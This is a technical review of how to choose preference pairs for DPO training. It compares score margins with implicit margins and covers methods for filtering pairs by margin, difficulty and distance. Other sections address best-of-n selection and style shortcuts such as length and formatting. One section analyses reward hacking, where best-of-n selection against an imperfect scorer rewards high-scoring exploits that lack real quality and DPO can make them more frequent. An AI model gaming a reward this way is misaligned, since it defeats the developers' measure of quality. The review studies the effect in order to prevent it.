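The score margin should be wide enough that the scorer has probably put the two answers in the right order. Beyond that, its size only weakly predicts how much the model will learn from a pair, partly because it doesn't reflect what the model already knows. This fits the results of the 21 pairings that Xiao and colleagues tried, where pairs of two high-scoring answers did badly but the widest margin was not the best. Researchers who filter finished sets of pairs have still reached conflicting rules, in large part because they use two different margins.

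### Two margins, two rankings

The score margin comes from outside the model, while the implicit margin, β[h(y⁺) − h(y⁻)], measures how far training has moved the model towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one. The two margins can rank the same pairs in opposite orders, as in these four invented cases.

| Pair | Chosen and rejected answer | Score margin | Implicit margin |
|---|---|---|---|
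| K | A correct explanation and a popular misconception | 6 | −3 |
| L | A correct explanation and a vague one | 4 | 0.2 |
| M | A complete answer and one that lacks a step | 2 | 1 |
| N | Two good answers, the better one in a style the model has learned to favour | 1 | 5 |

The score margin ranks the pairs K, L, M, N, and the implicit margin ranks them in the reverse order. Pair K is the hardest to interpret because either the model is wrong in a way that training should correct or the scorer has made a mistake, and the two margins aren't enough to tell which.

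The score margin can be negative too. This never happens when one consistent scorer both selects and measures the pair. But in many existing data sets, people or another model picked the winner, and a reward model that scores the pair later may give the loser the higher score.

Implicit margins are all zero at the start of DPO, so selecting pairs by them requires a model that has already had some preference training, or a substitute measure. Each team solved this differently, which matters when their results conflict.

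### Wide margins as protection against wrong labels

Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Less is More* for pairs with wide margins on both measures. Their theory starts from noisy labels, which shrink the reward differences that a model learns. For example, if the true reward difference between two answers is 2, the better one should win 88% of comparisons. If a random error adds 2 to that difference or subtracts 2 from it each time, the better answer wins only 74%, and a reward model fitted to these labels learns a difference of 1.05. Selecting for wide margins tends to enlarge the learned differences, because errors rarely reverse a wide pair and the errors in the selected pairs tend to favour the chosen answer. The differences can then become too large, so training still needs regularisation or early stopping.

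To test this, Deng and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on 2,000 pairs from each of three data sets: summaries of Reddit posts, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, and UltraFeedback. The score margins came from a Skywork reward model, and the implicit margins came from a copy of the 3B model trained with DPO on 2,000 random pairs. The table shows win rates as judged by GPT-4.

| Pairs kept | Summaries | Dialogues | UltraFeedback |
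|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| Largest score margin | 66.3 | 82.3 | 91.2 |
| Score margin near zero | 42.0 | 76.5 | 73.3 |
| Most negative score margin | 22.0 | 69.8 | 25.8 |
| Largest implicit margin | 30.8 | 92.3 | 89.8 |
| Implicit margin near zero | 43.0 | 81.3 | 77.1 |
| Most negative implicit margin | 19.8 | 32.0 | 37.0 |
| Both margins combined | 83.3 | 90.3 | 91.7 |
| All pairs | 36.8 | 92.0 | 81.0 |

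Training on pairs with margins near zero gave worse results than training on random pairs on every data set, for both score margins and implicit margins. Pairs with the most negative implicit margins gave far worse results still. The training loss fell about as quickly on these pairs as on those with very positive implicit margins, so the model had no trouble learning these preferences, but they were bad ones to learn. Neither margin was dependable alone. Pairs with the largest implicit margins gave worse results than random pairs on summaries, and those with the largest score margins were no better than random pairs on dialogues.

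The combined rule first converts each margin into a probability that the label is right, p₁ from the scorer and p₂ from the small model. It then treats the two as independent pieces of evidence:

$$p=\frac{p_1p_2}{p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2)}$$

If the scorer gives 0.9, a 0.9 from the model raises the result to 0.99, a 0.5 leaves it at 0.9, and a 0.1 lowers it to 0.5. Pair K therefore no longer ranks first.

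Deng and colleagues also filtered pairs made from the best and worst of five on-policy answers. Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached a length-controlled win rate of 36.4% on AlpacaEval 2 when trained on the top 10% of these pairs, compared with 32.3% for all of them and 31.5% for a random 10%. Selecting by score margin alone gave 35.1%. Part of the gain from filtering may come from using two reward models, since the small PairRM model picked the best and worst answers and the stronger Skywork model filtered the pairs. The researchers also found that a pair with the widest margin in its pool under one reward model could be ambiguous under another of similar quality, so a wide margin from one model doesn't guarantee a clear difference between the answers.

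### Difficulty depends on the model

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, drop the pairs that are difficult for a model. They split the data in half, train a model on one half with DPO, and compute its loss on each pair in the other half. They do this for three random splits, and average each pair's three losses to get its difficulty. So a difficult pair has a low implicit margin m. The loss is 3.05 for K, 0.60 for L, 0.31 for M and 0.007 for N, so a developer who keeps the easiest half keeps M and N.

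Across 40 training runs with four models and varying data, 300 test pairs became learnable in much the same order, so the difficulty ranking is fairly stable. But the score margin hardly predicted difficulty. The margins of easy, medium and difficult pairs overlapped heavily, whether the score came from a reward model or from GPT-4. Filtering by score margin therefore removes different pairs than filtering by difficulty does.

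Gao and colleagues trained four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on UltraFeedback. Adding the difficult pairs lowered the win rate, as judged by a reward model, by an average of 9.4 points. Keeping only the easiest half of the pairs raised Mistral-7B's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 15.1% to 27.1%, and Llama-3-8B's from 18.2% to 24.9%. Gao and colleagues took the DPO baselines for both of these comparisons from earlier work by Meng and colleagues, so differences in training settings may account for some of the gain.

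The best share of data to keep grew with model size. On a set of 7,000 pairs, it was 64% for a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters, 71% for 7 billion and 81% for 14 billion. Gao and colleagues conclude that difficult pairs exceed a small model's capacity. They also tested whether wrong labels were the cause by reversing the labels of the most difficult 40%, which did not help. That test can't rule out wrong labels, because if half of those labels were wrong, reversing them all would break as many as it fixed. Gao and colleagues say themselves that two of the three most difficult pairs they print are mislabeled. The trend with model size is better evidence for the capacity explanation, since the labels were the same for every model.

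Dropping difficult pairs can also weaken a skill. Mistral-7B solved 40.7% of GSM8K's mathematics problems before DPO, 30.4% after ordinary DPO, and 14.5% after DPO on only the easiest half of the pairs. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead gave 28.6%. Gao and colleagues attribute the drop partly to answers in the wrong format and partly to the removal of mathematics problems, which are often among the difficult pairs.

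The method also favours long answers, as they acknowledge. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) retested it in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, using Llama-3-8B with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The method's raw win rate was 30.4%, compared with 16.8% for DPO, but it fell slightly behind, 8.9% to 9.4%, once the benchmark corrected for length. Longer answers may therefore explain much of the original gain.

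### Pairs the model has not yet separated

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) apply the opposite rule to the same quantity in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*. They keep the 10% of pairs with the smallest implicit margins, counting negative values as smaller than zero, so they would take K first and L next. They choose these pairs because the DPO weight, βσ(−m), is larger for pairs the model has not yet separated.

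Their implicit margins come from comparing a Llama-3-8B model that had gone through several rounds of DPO with its earlier fine-tuned version. They used the selected pairs to train two other models: Tülu-3-8B-SFT with DPO, and a reward model based on Gemma-2-2B. The table shows the DPO model's length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and the reward model's accuracy on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better answer.

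| Data set | DPO, selected 10% | DPO, random 10% | DPO, all pairs | Reward model, selected 10% | Reward model, random 10% | Reward model, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP (human votes) | 17.9 | 16.6 | 17.8 | 70.6 | 68.8 | 70.1 |
| Skywork | 20.6 | 19.6 | 18.1 | 75.9 | 71.9 | 78.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4 | 17.5 | 18.4 | 73.3 | 70.2 | 73.9 |
| RLHFlow | 19.9 | 18.6 | 18.7 | 75.2 | 73.9 | 75.6 |

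For DPO, selection beat random choice by 0.9 to 1.3 points. Each gain was smaller than the standard error of about 1.4 points for 805 questions, although all four were positive. The gains for reward models were larger, at 1.3 to 4.0 points. On the Skywork data, the whole process, including selection, took 83 minutes, compared with 126 for DPO on all pairs.

The theoretical argument is weaker than these results. It applies to the model Qi and colleagues use to measure margins, but they train a different model, for which every pair has the same weight at the start of DPO. The argument also assumes that implicit margins are positive. But if the selecting model ranks more than 10% of pairs opposite to their labels, every pair in the selected 10% has a negative margin.

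Deng and colleagues found pairs of that kind harmful on UltraFeedback and other data sets. The difference may come from the models used to select the pairs. Deng and colleagues used a model trained on a sample of the same data, so a strong disagreement between the model and a label probably meant that the label was inconsistent with the others. Qi and colleagues used a model trained on other data, so it may also have disagreed with valid preferences that were unlike its training data. Running both selecting models on one data set would test this explanation.

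### Combining the two margins

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, use both margins to estimate how much a model still has to learn from a pair. In the theory behind DPO, the ideal policy's implicit margin equals the difference in reward. The distance between the two is therefore the part not yet learned. Their measure, called alignment potential, is

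$$M_{\text{AP}}=|\text{score margin}|-|\text{implicit margin}|.$$

This gives 3 for K, 3.8 for L, 1 for M and −4 for N, so L comes first. The scorer clearly separates the two responses in L, while the model has almost no preference between them.

The absolute values keep K from winning. With signed margins it would score 9, far ahead of the others. Huang and colleagues give a real example in which the scorer scored a wrong answer 6.2 higher than the right one, while the model scored the right one 5.5 higher. The signed difference is 11.7, about seven times the average in that data set, but the alignment potential is 0.7, below average. They also had GPT-4 recheck the top 10% of pairs under each version, and it agreed with the labels more often for the version with absolute values.

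Before training, they replace DPO's implicit margin with SimPO's, which is β times the difference between the two answers' average log-probability per token. This margin reflects how probable each answer is under the starting model, which is not quite the same as what the model has learned about their quality. A developer also has to tune β, because the ranking follows the score margin alone when β is tiny and the implicit margin alone when it is huge.

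Huang and colleagues started with pairs of the best and worst of five answers and kept 40% of them, about 24,000 pairs. Selecting the pairs by alignment potential rather than at random raised the length-controlled win rate by 2.5 points for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 6.2 points for Gemma-2-9B-it. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the gains were 4.7 and 7.1 points. Selecting only by large score margins or only by small implicit margins gave smaller gains.

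In another experiment, the researchers selected 10,000 pairs from new data that the models created by rewriting prompts. Selecting by alignment potential instead of score margin raised the length-controlled win rate by 0.1 to 2.9 points across two models and two losses. So the implicit margin adds information, though sometimes very little.

A wide implicit margin suggests that the label is right, but also that the model has little left to learn from the pair. Checking the label can matter more when labels are noisy, as in the experiments by Deng and colleagues. If a good scorer provides the labels, a developer can focus on pairs the model has not yet learned. Pairs like L are attractive in both cases, because the scores support the label and the model has not yet separated the answers.

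### A different loss for close pairs

Pang and colleagues keep close pairs but train on them differently. They define a pair's difficulty by its score margin, using the ratings that come with UltraFeedback. Gao and colleagues also call some pairs difficult, but they measured a different property. In Pang and colleagues' first test, on three sets of 5,000 pairs, DPO worked best on the pairs with the widest margins and worst on the closest ones.

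Their method, MixDPO, has two stages. The model first trains with DPO on pairs with a margin of at least 0.5, from widest to narrowest. It then learns to imitate the chosen answers from the 7,387 closer pairs, without using the rejected ones. If two good answers are almost equal, mislabeling which is better does no harm in this second stage, because the model imitates a good answer either way. Imitation also can't lower the chosen answer's probability the way DPO on similar answers can.

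| Training of Llama-3-8B | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | 9.4 | 16.8 | 20.4 |
| MixDPO, threshold 0.5 | 14.4 | 36.7 | 16.6 |
| MixDPO, threshold 1 | 6.5 | 25.5 | – |
| MixDPO, threshold 1.5 | 3.8 | 2.6 | – |

MixDPO did better than DPO on AlpacaEval 2 but worse on Arena-Hard. It was also extremely sensitive to the threshold. With a threshold of 1.5, the imitation stage covered about half of the data and left the model worse than DPO on both AlpacaEval 2 measures. A long final stage of imitation may undo what DPO taught, particularly since a pair with a small margin can consist of two equally poor answers. Requiring a minimum score for the chosen answer, as the LLM-jp-4 recipe does, might make the method more robust.

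### Does selection beat random choice?

Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, tested selection at an earlier stage, before the pairs are labeled. In online DPO, the model writes new answers throughout training and a judge labels some of the resulting pairs. Active preference learning tries to choose the pairs that are most useful to label. In the version they tested, the method first picks the prompts on which the model's answers are least predictable, then the pairs with the largest implicit margin in either direction.

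The experiments used four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, trained for harmlessness, helpfulness and instruction following. The judges ranged from a small reward model to OpenAI's GPT-5. Active selection gave no consistent gain in win rate over randomly chosen pairs, and each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long.

Active selection did help one fragile model, Gemma-2B. When that model trained for harmlessness on random pairs, some runs collapsed, and its accuracy on general benchmarks fell by an average of 9.6 points with one judge and 12.4 with another. With active selection, the average change was close to zero for both judges. The effect was much smaller for Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B.

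Oh and colleagues suggest that modern models learn most of what they need in pretraining, so preference training mainly adjusts their style, and almost any varied sample of their own answers is enough. If so, elaborate selection should help less as starting models improve. However, they tested only one selection method and no model above 7 billion parameters.

The result doesn't rule out filtering pairs after a scorer has rated them. Active selection has no score margin to use, and because it prefers large implicit margins in either direction, it would select both N and K from the invented pairs. Deng and colleagues also used fresh on-policy answers, but filtered them after scoring. Over three rounds, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached a length-controlled win rate of 48.5% with 5,000 of the 20,000 pairs in each round, compared with 44.5% with all of them. In a best-of-n pipeline, every candidate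 already has a score, so filtering on the score margin takes almost no extra computation. A method that needs more computation should have to beat both that filter and a random subset of the same size.

### Margin relative to distance

Two answers can differ in many ways that have nothing to do with quality. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, therefore divide the wanted difference by the total difference. The name stands for distance-calibrated reward margin:

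$$\text{DCRM}=\frac{\sigma(r_\Delta)-0.5}{e_\Delta+p_\Delta+1}$$

- $r_\Delta$ is the score margin.
- $e_\Delta$ is the edit distance, the number of tokens to insert, delete or replace to turn one answer into the other.
- $p_\Delta$ is the absolute difference between the two answers' log-probabilities under the reference model.

For example, a pair with a score margin of 0.04 and a total distance of 500 has a DCRM of 2.0 × 10⁻⁵. A pair with a margin of 0.03 and a distance of 250 has 3.0 × 10⁻⁵, so it ranks higher despite its smaller margin.

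Huang and Goyal trained small Llama models on many versions of UltraFeedback and compared each data set's average DCRM with the improvement on AlpacaEval. The correlation was 0.59 for DCRM, 0.43 for the score margin alone, and −0.51 and −0.55 for the two distances, so distance predicted improvement better than the margin did. But the data sets also differed in which model wrote the answers. Pairs written by the model being trained had small distances and often gave the best results, which could account for part of the correlations.

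A fairer test keeps the pool of answers fixed and changes only the pairing. From five answers, Huang and Goyal chose the pair with the highest DCRM instead of the best and worst. For Llama-3.2-1B, this cut the average edit distance from 434 to 356 tokens and the difference in log-probability from 120 to 64, while the score margin fell by only 15%. They report better performance with this pairing. The most extreme pair is therefore not always the best one, even in a pool of only five answers.

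Selecting pairs by DCRM carries some risk. Edit distance grows with length, so DCRM favours pairs of short answers. It also favours pairs of similar answers, and Razin and colleagues found that training on such pairs can lower the chosen answer's probability. The re-paired answers still differed by hundreds of tokens, but a pool full of near-duplicates would also require a minimum distance between paired answers.

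### Putting the margin into the loss

A developer can also keep all the pairs and tell the loss how far apart each should be. DPO already contains a target of this kind. Let d be a model's log-probability for the chosen answer minus its log-probability for the rejected one. The implicit margin is then

$$m=\beta\,(d_\theta-d_{\text{ref}}).$$

The reference model's difference, $d_{\text{ref}}$, is the target that the trained model's difference must exceed. If the reference model gives the chosen answer a log-probability 10 higher, the trained model needs a lead of more than 10 before m becomes positive. If the reference model favours the rejected answer, the trained model can exceed the target while still favouring the rejected answer. The target thus varies from pair to pair, but it depends on the reference model's tendencies and the lengths of the answers, not on how much better the chosen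 answer is. SimPO drops the reference model and sets one fixed target for every pair.

The simplest way to use the score margin is to subtract a target t, proportional to that margin, from m inside the sigmoid. This raises the starting weight on the pair from 0.5β to 0.73β for t = 1 and to 0.95β for t = 3. Pairs with a wide score margin keep a high weight for longer, but increasing the implicit margin still lowers the loss, however large that margin already is.

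Margin matching preference optimization (MMPO), a 2024 method, gives the loss a stopping point. It converts the score margin s into a target probability q = σ(γs), where γ is a scaling constant, and trains with

$$-q\log\sigma(m)-(1-q)\log\sigma(-m).$$

This loss is lowest at m = γs. In the Moon example with γ = 0.5, A against B has a score margin of 1 and a target probability of 0.62, while A against E has a margin of 7 and a target probability of 0.97. The first update pushes almost four times as hard on A against E. Training then aims for implicit margins of 0.5 and 3.5, and reduces any margin that exceeds its target. Choosing the best and worst answers from a batch doesn't by itself limit the implicit margin. The MMPO paper reports gains over DPO on MT-Bench and RewardBench. The method requires scores with a meaningful scale, since doubling every score would double every target margin.

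People find it hard to give consistent scores, so *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) has them judge which of two pairs shows the clearer difference, which is easier. An annotator might say that A beats E more clearly than A beats B. The method uses these comparisons to infer a separate target for each pair. On UltraFeedback, it beat DPO with a fixed target and even DPO with the true score margins. However, training that made the model better at classifying weak preferences could make the answers it generated worse.

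Margin terms make less difference after strict filtering. With γ = 0.5, score margins of 5 and 7 give target probabilities of 0.92 and 0.97, so the loss treats the two pairs almost alike. The terms matter more when a developer keeps close pairs, because the model can then learn a small preference, rather than an unlimited one, from a pair one point apart.

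## What separates the best and worst samples besides quality?

The best and worst of n samples differ in everything that affects their scores, including the scorer's mistakes and its bias toward features such as length and formatting. A larger n widens all of these differences. Whether this is harmful depends on how the scorer's errors are distributed and whether a model can tell the two answers apart without learning anything about quality.

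### Selecting extremes also selects errors

Suppose an answer's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best of five answers then scores 1.64 on average, and half of that is error because quality and error vary equally. The worst of five scores -1.64 on average, again half from error, so it is worse than a typical answer but its score also understates its quality.

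| n | Average score of the best | Part due to error | Average score margin | Average true gap | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.60 | 0.80 | 25% |
| 5 | 1.64 | 0.82 | 3.29 | 1.64 | about 8% |
| 200 | 3.88 | 1.94 | 7.77 | 3.88 | under 0.1% |

The score margin is twice the true gap at every n, but the pairs are more likely to be ordered correctly as n grows. The GPT-4 check in *West-of-N* showed the same trend. Normally distributed error of constant size therefore can't explain why Xiao and colleagues got worse results from best-against-worst pairs in large pools.

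### When error makes a larger n harmful

Gao, Schulman and Hilton described in 2023 how optimising hard against a reward model can raise its scores while true quality falls. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model or a selection rule gets a high score without the intended quality. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, work out when best-of-n selection fails in this way. If Q(u) is the average true quality of answers at score quantile u, the expected quality of the best of n is

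$$V(n)=\int_0^1 Q(u)\,n\,u^{n-1}\,du.$$

As n grows, the weight n·uⁿ⁻¹ shifts towards the highest-scoring answers. At n = 64, about half of it lies above the 99th percentile. Quality can therefore fall as n grows only if Q decreases somewhere, and a decrease that starts closer to the top shows up at a larger n.

Whether Q turns downward depends on whether high quality or a large error better explains an extreme score. The next table compares an answer of quality 1 with an answer of quality 0 under three error distributions of unit scale. Each entry shows how many times more likely the better answer is to get that score.

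| Error distribution | Score of 5 | Score of 10 | Score of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 90 | 13,000 | about 10⁴³ |
| Laplace (exponential tails) | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom (heavy tails) | 2.2 | 1.5 | 1.04 |

Gui, Shao and colleagues prove how best-of-n behaves when quality is bounded above and below and the score's error is independent of quality. If the error is normal, a higher score is always stronger evidence of quality, so best-of-n keeps improving as n grows. If the error is Laplace, the evidence stops getting stronger and quality levels off. If the error is heavy-tailed, an extreme score is almost no evidence of quality, so the highest-scoring answer in a very large pool is no better than a random one.

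Normally distributed error can also do harm if it is larger for bad answers. The highest scores then go mostly to bad answers with large errors, and best-of-n can do worse than choosing at random. In one simulation where selection failed, the scorer ranked 83% of pairs correctly, so good average accuracy doesn't rule the problem out.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, describe the same effect as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring incorrect one. Suppose the scores of both kinds of answer are normally distributed. If correct answers score higher on average but incorrect ones vary more, accuracy first rises with n and later falls towards zero. Let d be the difference between the two mean scores and s the difference between the two standard deviations. The top incorrect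 answer catches up at roughly

$$n^*=e^{d^2/(2s^2)}.$$

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.5, n* is about 7. If the second standard deviation is 1.25 instead, n* is about 3,000. So a modest change in the scorer can determine whether a pool of 200 is safe.

Limiting n also limits the damage, because best-of-n can only return an answer that the model has written. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that the chance of finding a rare exploit depends on its probability and the number of draws. An exploit that the model writes once in 1,000 answers appears in 0.5% of pools of five and 18% of pools of 200. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds that, for one class of heavy-tailed rewards, the reward that selection can reach grows only as a power of log n, and best-of-n avoids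 the severe failure that can occur in reinforcement learning with a drift penalty.

Failures were rare when Gui, Shao and colleagues applied 13 reward models to five tasks, with 32 real answers per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top eighth of answers by score was at least as good as the average answer. The six exceptions all involved writing programs. In the worst of these, the highest-scoring of 32 programs was correct 17 percentage points less often than one picked at random. Limiting n, with the limit chosen on separate prompts, recovered an average of about 9 points in the six exceptions and less than 1 point across all 65 combinations.

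In these studies, selecting an answer leaves the model unchanged. DPO would also make the selected answer more likely, so an exploit that is selected in one round of training could appear more often in the next round's samples. One precaution is to rely less on the single top score. In robot control, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that a larger n increasingly favoured actions with overestimated scores, and that choosing at random among the high scorers helped modestly. Preference data allow a similar precaution with little loss in performance, since Xiao and colleagues found that a chosen answer two standard deviations above the mean worked about as well as the maximum.

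### What sits at the bottom

Nobody seems to have published a catalogue of what worst-of-n answers look like, but models produce broken text often enough to matter. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) found looping or otherwise degenerate text in 6.8% of generations, ranging from 1.9% for DeepSeek's models to 10.3% for Qwen's. The prompts set no topic, so the rate in ordinary chat is probably lower.

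If only 1% of answers are broken, independently of one another, and the scorer always ranks them last, the worst answer is broken in 5% of pools of five and 87% of pools of 200. The fifth-lowest answer of 200, roughly two standard deviations below the mean, is broken in only 5% of pools. Rejecting the fifth-lowest answer instead of the lowest could therefore change the rejected answers from mostly broken to mostly ordinary, which would fit the large gain that Xiao and colleagues got from this small change. The difference between the two positions would be smaller if a few prompts produced most of the broken answers.

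Training against broken text can be useful when the model produces a lot of it. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) describes DPO on pairs in which only the rejected answer contained loops or repetitions. On a test set of prompts that tended to cause loops, the number of looping answers fell by at least two thirds. But if a model loops on only 1% of ordinary prompts, fixing the loops can improve its answers only on that 1%, while in best-against-worst selection from a large pool, most of the rejected answers might be loops.

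Some of the lowest scores are mistakes. In reinforcement learning, developers usually penalise an answer that reaches the length limit and gets cut off. *DAPO* (2025) warns that this can punish sound reasoning for being long, which adds noise and can disrupt training. One of its remedies is to leave truncated answers out of the update. A developer who builds preference pairs can likewise remove truncated answers from the pool before picking the worst, which is easy when the sampling software records why each answer ended.

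### Shortcuts between two generators

So far the errors have been random, but a real scorer's errors often depend on features of the text, as when it favors answers with lists. The model can then learn a shortcut, a surface feature that predicts which answer is chosen regardless of quality. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, October 2026) examines shortcuts in data from one large and one small model, the source recommended under the delta learning hypothesis as a substitute for a judge.

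Take a feature that an answer either has or lacks, such as bold text. Let p_c be the share of the large model's answers that have it and p_r the share of the small model's. Someone who guesses the label from this feature alone, and tosses a coin when both answers or neither have it, is right with probability

$$\text{Acc}=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,|p_c-p_r|.$$

If the large model uses bold text in 80% of its answers and the small one in 30%, a guess based only on bold text identifies the large model's answer 75% of the time. More data doesn't help, because every pair comes from the same two models. Averages over a data set can also hide a shortcut. Suppose the large model uses bold text more often than the small one in mathematics (90% versus 50%) and less often in code (30% versus 70%). With equal numbers of mathematics and code prompts, the overall rates are identical, but a model that can tell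 mathematics from code can still guess right 70% of the time.

Curci and colleagues measured the effect by keeping the prompts of an existing data set and replacing the answers. The original answers came from many models, and a language-model judge had ranked them. The table shows the length gaps in the data and the change in OLMo2-1B-SFT's average score on four benchmarks after DPO on each version.

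| Source of the pairs | Chosen answer longer | Median extra length (characters) | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many models, ranked by a judge | 55% | 64 | +4.80 |
| Qwen3-4B over 0.6B | 82% | 510 | +0.46 |
| Qwen3-32B over 0.6B | 81% | 524 | +0.67 |
| Gemma2-27B over 9B | 87% | 723 | −0.53 |
| OLMo2-7B over 1B | 48% | 0 | −0.88 |
| OLMo2-32B over 1B | 44% | −8 | −0.44 |

The five single pairs averaged −0.14 points. Length can't be the main reason, since the OLMo2 pairs had almost no length gap and still did worse than the Qwen pairs. The training loss also corrected for length, and the researchers had discarded truncated answers.

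Formatting is a more likely cause. The researchers described each answer to GSM8K's math problems using 11 style features, such as bold text, bullet points and the markers around a final answer. A simple classifier given only these features separated chosen from rejected answers with an AUROC of 83% for one OLMo2 pair. (AUROC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random chosen answer above a random rejected one.) The AUROC was 100% for another pair, which the researchers picked to show how extreme the problem can be. Models trained on single-pair data also ordered the training pairs about 27 percentage points more accurately than models trained on the judged data, without a matching gain on benchmarks.

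This evidence is indirect, because nobody removed the style features and trained again. The judged data also differed in who wrote the answers and how reliable the labels were. Single pairs don't always fail. Geng and colleagues gained six points on an 8-billion-parameter model with answers from two Qwen models, and the *Olmo 3* team got good results by preferring Qwen3-32B's answers to Qwen3-0.6B's, one of the pairs in the table. Both teams trained larger models, which may make better use of the difference in quality, but no experiment has tested that explanation.

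Curci and colleagues then varied the generators without adding a judge. They sorted nine models into three tiers by benchmark scores and drew the chosen answer from a higher tier than the rejected one. The table shows average gains over seven benchmarks.

| Model in training | Average single pair | Nine generators | Many models with a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | +0.55 | +1.45 | +3.18 |
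| Gemma2-2B | +0.82 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | +0.15 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.14 | +0.06 | +0.52 |

Using more varied generators helped three of the four models but closed at most two-fifths of the gap with the judged data. For Qwen1.5-4B, the gain came entirely from the instruction-following test IFEval, and the average of the other six benchmarks fell. Variety therefore seems to weaken shortcuts, but it doesn't replace a judge that compares the answers.

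### A stronger model's answers in safety training

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, found a similar problem when they trained models to resist harmful requests. They started with six models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters and already trained on example conversations, half of which were about safety. They then trained each model with DPO on 10,000 safety-related prompts, using pairs from several sources. GPT-4o judged the trained models' responses to 100 harmful requests, and the table shows how often it gave the highest rating for harm.

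| Chosen and rejected answers | Average of six models | Range |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's answer over the model's own | 54% | 30–66% |
| A larger open model's answer over the model's own | 55% | 33–69% |
| Best over worst from 11 models | 22% | 4–39% |
| Pairs labelled by people | 26% | 4–41% |
| Best over worst of the model's own answers | 14% | 1–29% |

Best-against-worst pairs from the model's own samples gave the lowest rate for all six models. A few differences between rows, such as 27% against 30% for Qwen2-7B, are too small to trust with only 100 requests. The choice of data made little difference on five general benchmarks.

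When GPT-4o's answers were used as the chosen ones, the training loss fell almost to zero within a few steps. A linear classifier also separated the chosen and rejected answers in these pairs nearly perfectly, whereas the model's own best and worst answers overlapped. Wang, Chen and colleagues conclude that the models learned to recognise the source of an answer instead of what made it safe. Across all their data sets, the safest models were those trained on moderately separable pairs. Models trained on pairs that were very hard to separate were less safe, perhaps because the two answers hardly differed in safety.

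Researchers looked for the shortcut in pairs that ranked human-preferred answers from an existing data set above a model's own. The harmful-response rate was 51% with the original pairs. It was 49% after they matched average lengths, 60% after they removed leftover formatting, and 53% when both answers were equally relevant to the prompt. None of these three features alone explains the high rate.

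The results can also be explained without a shortcut. In the first two rows of the table, the model's own answer is always rejected, even when it is a good refusal, so training pushes the model away from some of its own safe behaviour. In the rows that pick the best and worst answers, a reward model can choose a safe answer from any source. That change could account for most of the improvement, since the pool of 11 models included GPT-4o and still brought the average down from 54% to 22%. Restricting the pool to the model's own answers lowered it by another 8 points. Pairing GPT-4o's answers with only the model's own unsafe answers would distinguish between the two explanations.

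Razin and colleagues found that training on on-policy pairs reduced refusals, which also seems to conflict with this result, but most of their pairs contrasted one refusal with another. Self-generated pairs are probably safer only when some responses in the pool are clearly safer than others.

### What carries over to samples from one model

When both answers come from the same model, knowing which model wrote them doesn't help predict the label. In the formula above, p_c and p_r are equal for any feature unrelated to the score, so such a feature predicts the label no better than chance. This removes many of the shortcuts that Curci and colleagues describe. Features that raise the score, or that tend to accompany quality, still differ between the best and worst answers, and a larger n makes the difference more predictable.

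The table shows how fast this happens for length. It gives the probability that the chosen answer is the longer one, assuming that length and score are jointly normal across the model's answers to a prompt.

| Correlation between length and score | n = 2 | n = 5 | n = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 53% | 57% | 65% |
| 0.3 | 60% | 69% | 89% |

A correlation of 0.3 is a mild preference, but with 200 samples it makes length predict the label as well as it did in the Gemma pairs. The same is true of any feature with the same correlation, including ones that nobody thinks to measure. Some of the correlation may be legitimate, because a complete answer is often longer than an incomplete one. True quality also becomes a better predictor as n grows, so a large n doesn't force the model to rely on length, but it does let the model reach a low loss that way if length is easier to learn.

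### Controlling length

Length is the easiest of these features to control. In the *Olmo 3* data, a fifth of the judged pairs had a chosen answer at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one, and for the pairs from two Qwen models the figure was 564. Training on such data can make a model's answers longer. On preferences from human annotators, *BA-DPO* (2026) found that DPO lengthened answers by 96 tokens for a 0.5-billion-parameter model and by 68 for an 8-billion one. But *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization* (2025) found opposite trends in two data sets, so training can also make answers too short.

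One remedy is to filter out pairs whose answers differ too much in length. The LLM-jp-4 recipe limits the ratio of the lengths, and the *Olmo 3* team limited the difference to 100 tokens in its chat and multi-turn data. The *Olmo 3* filter lowered scores after DPO, especially in mathematics, where longer answers help, but the team's own readers almost always preferred the shorter answers. After the later reinforcement-learning stage, the model trained on filtered pairs was better, and its training had been more stable. The team suggests that a concise model makes better use of the fixed length limit in that stage.

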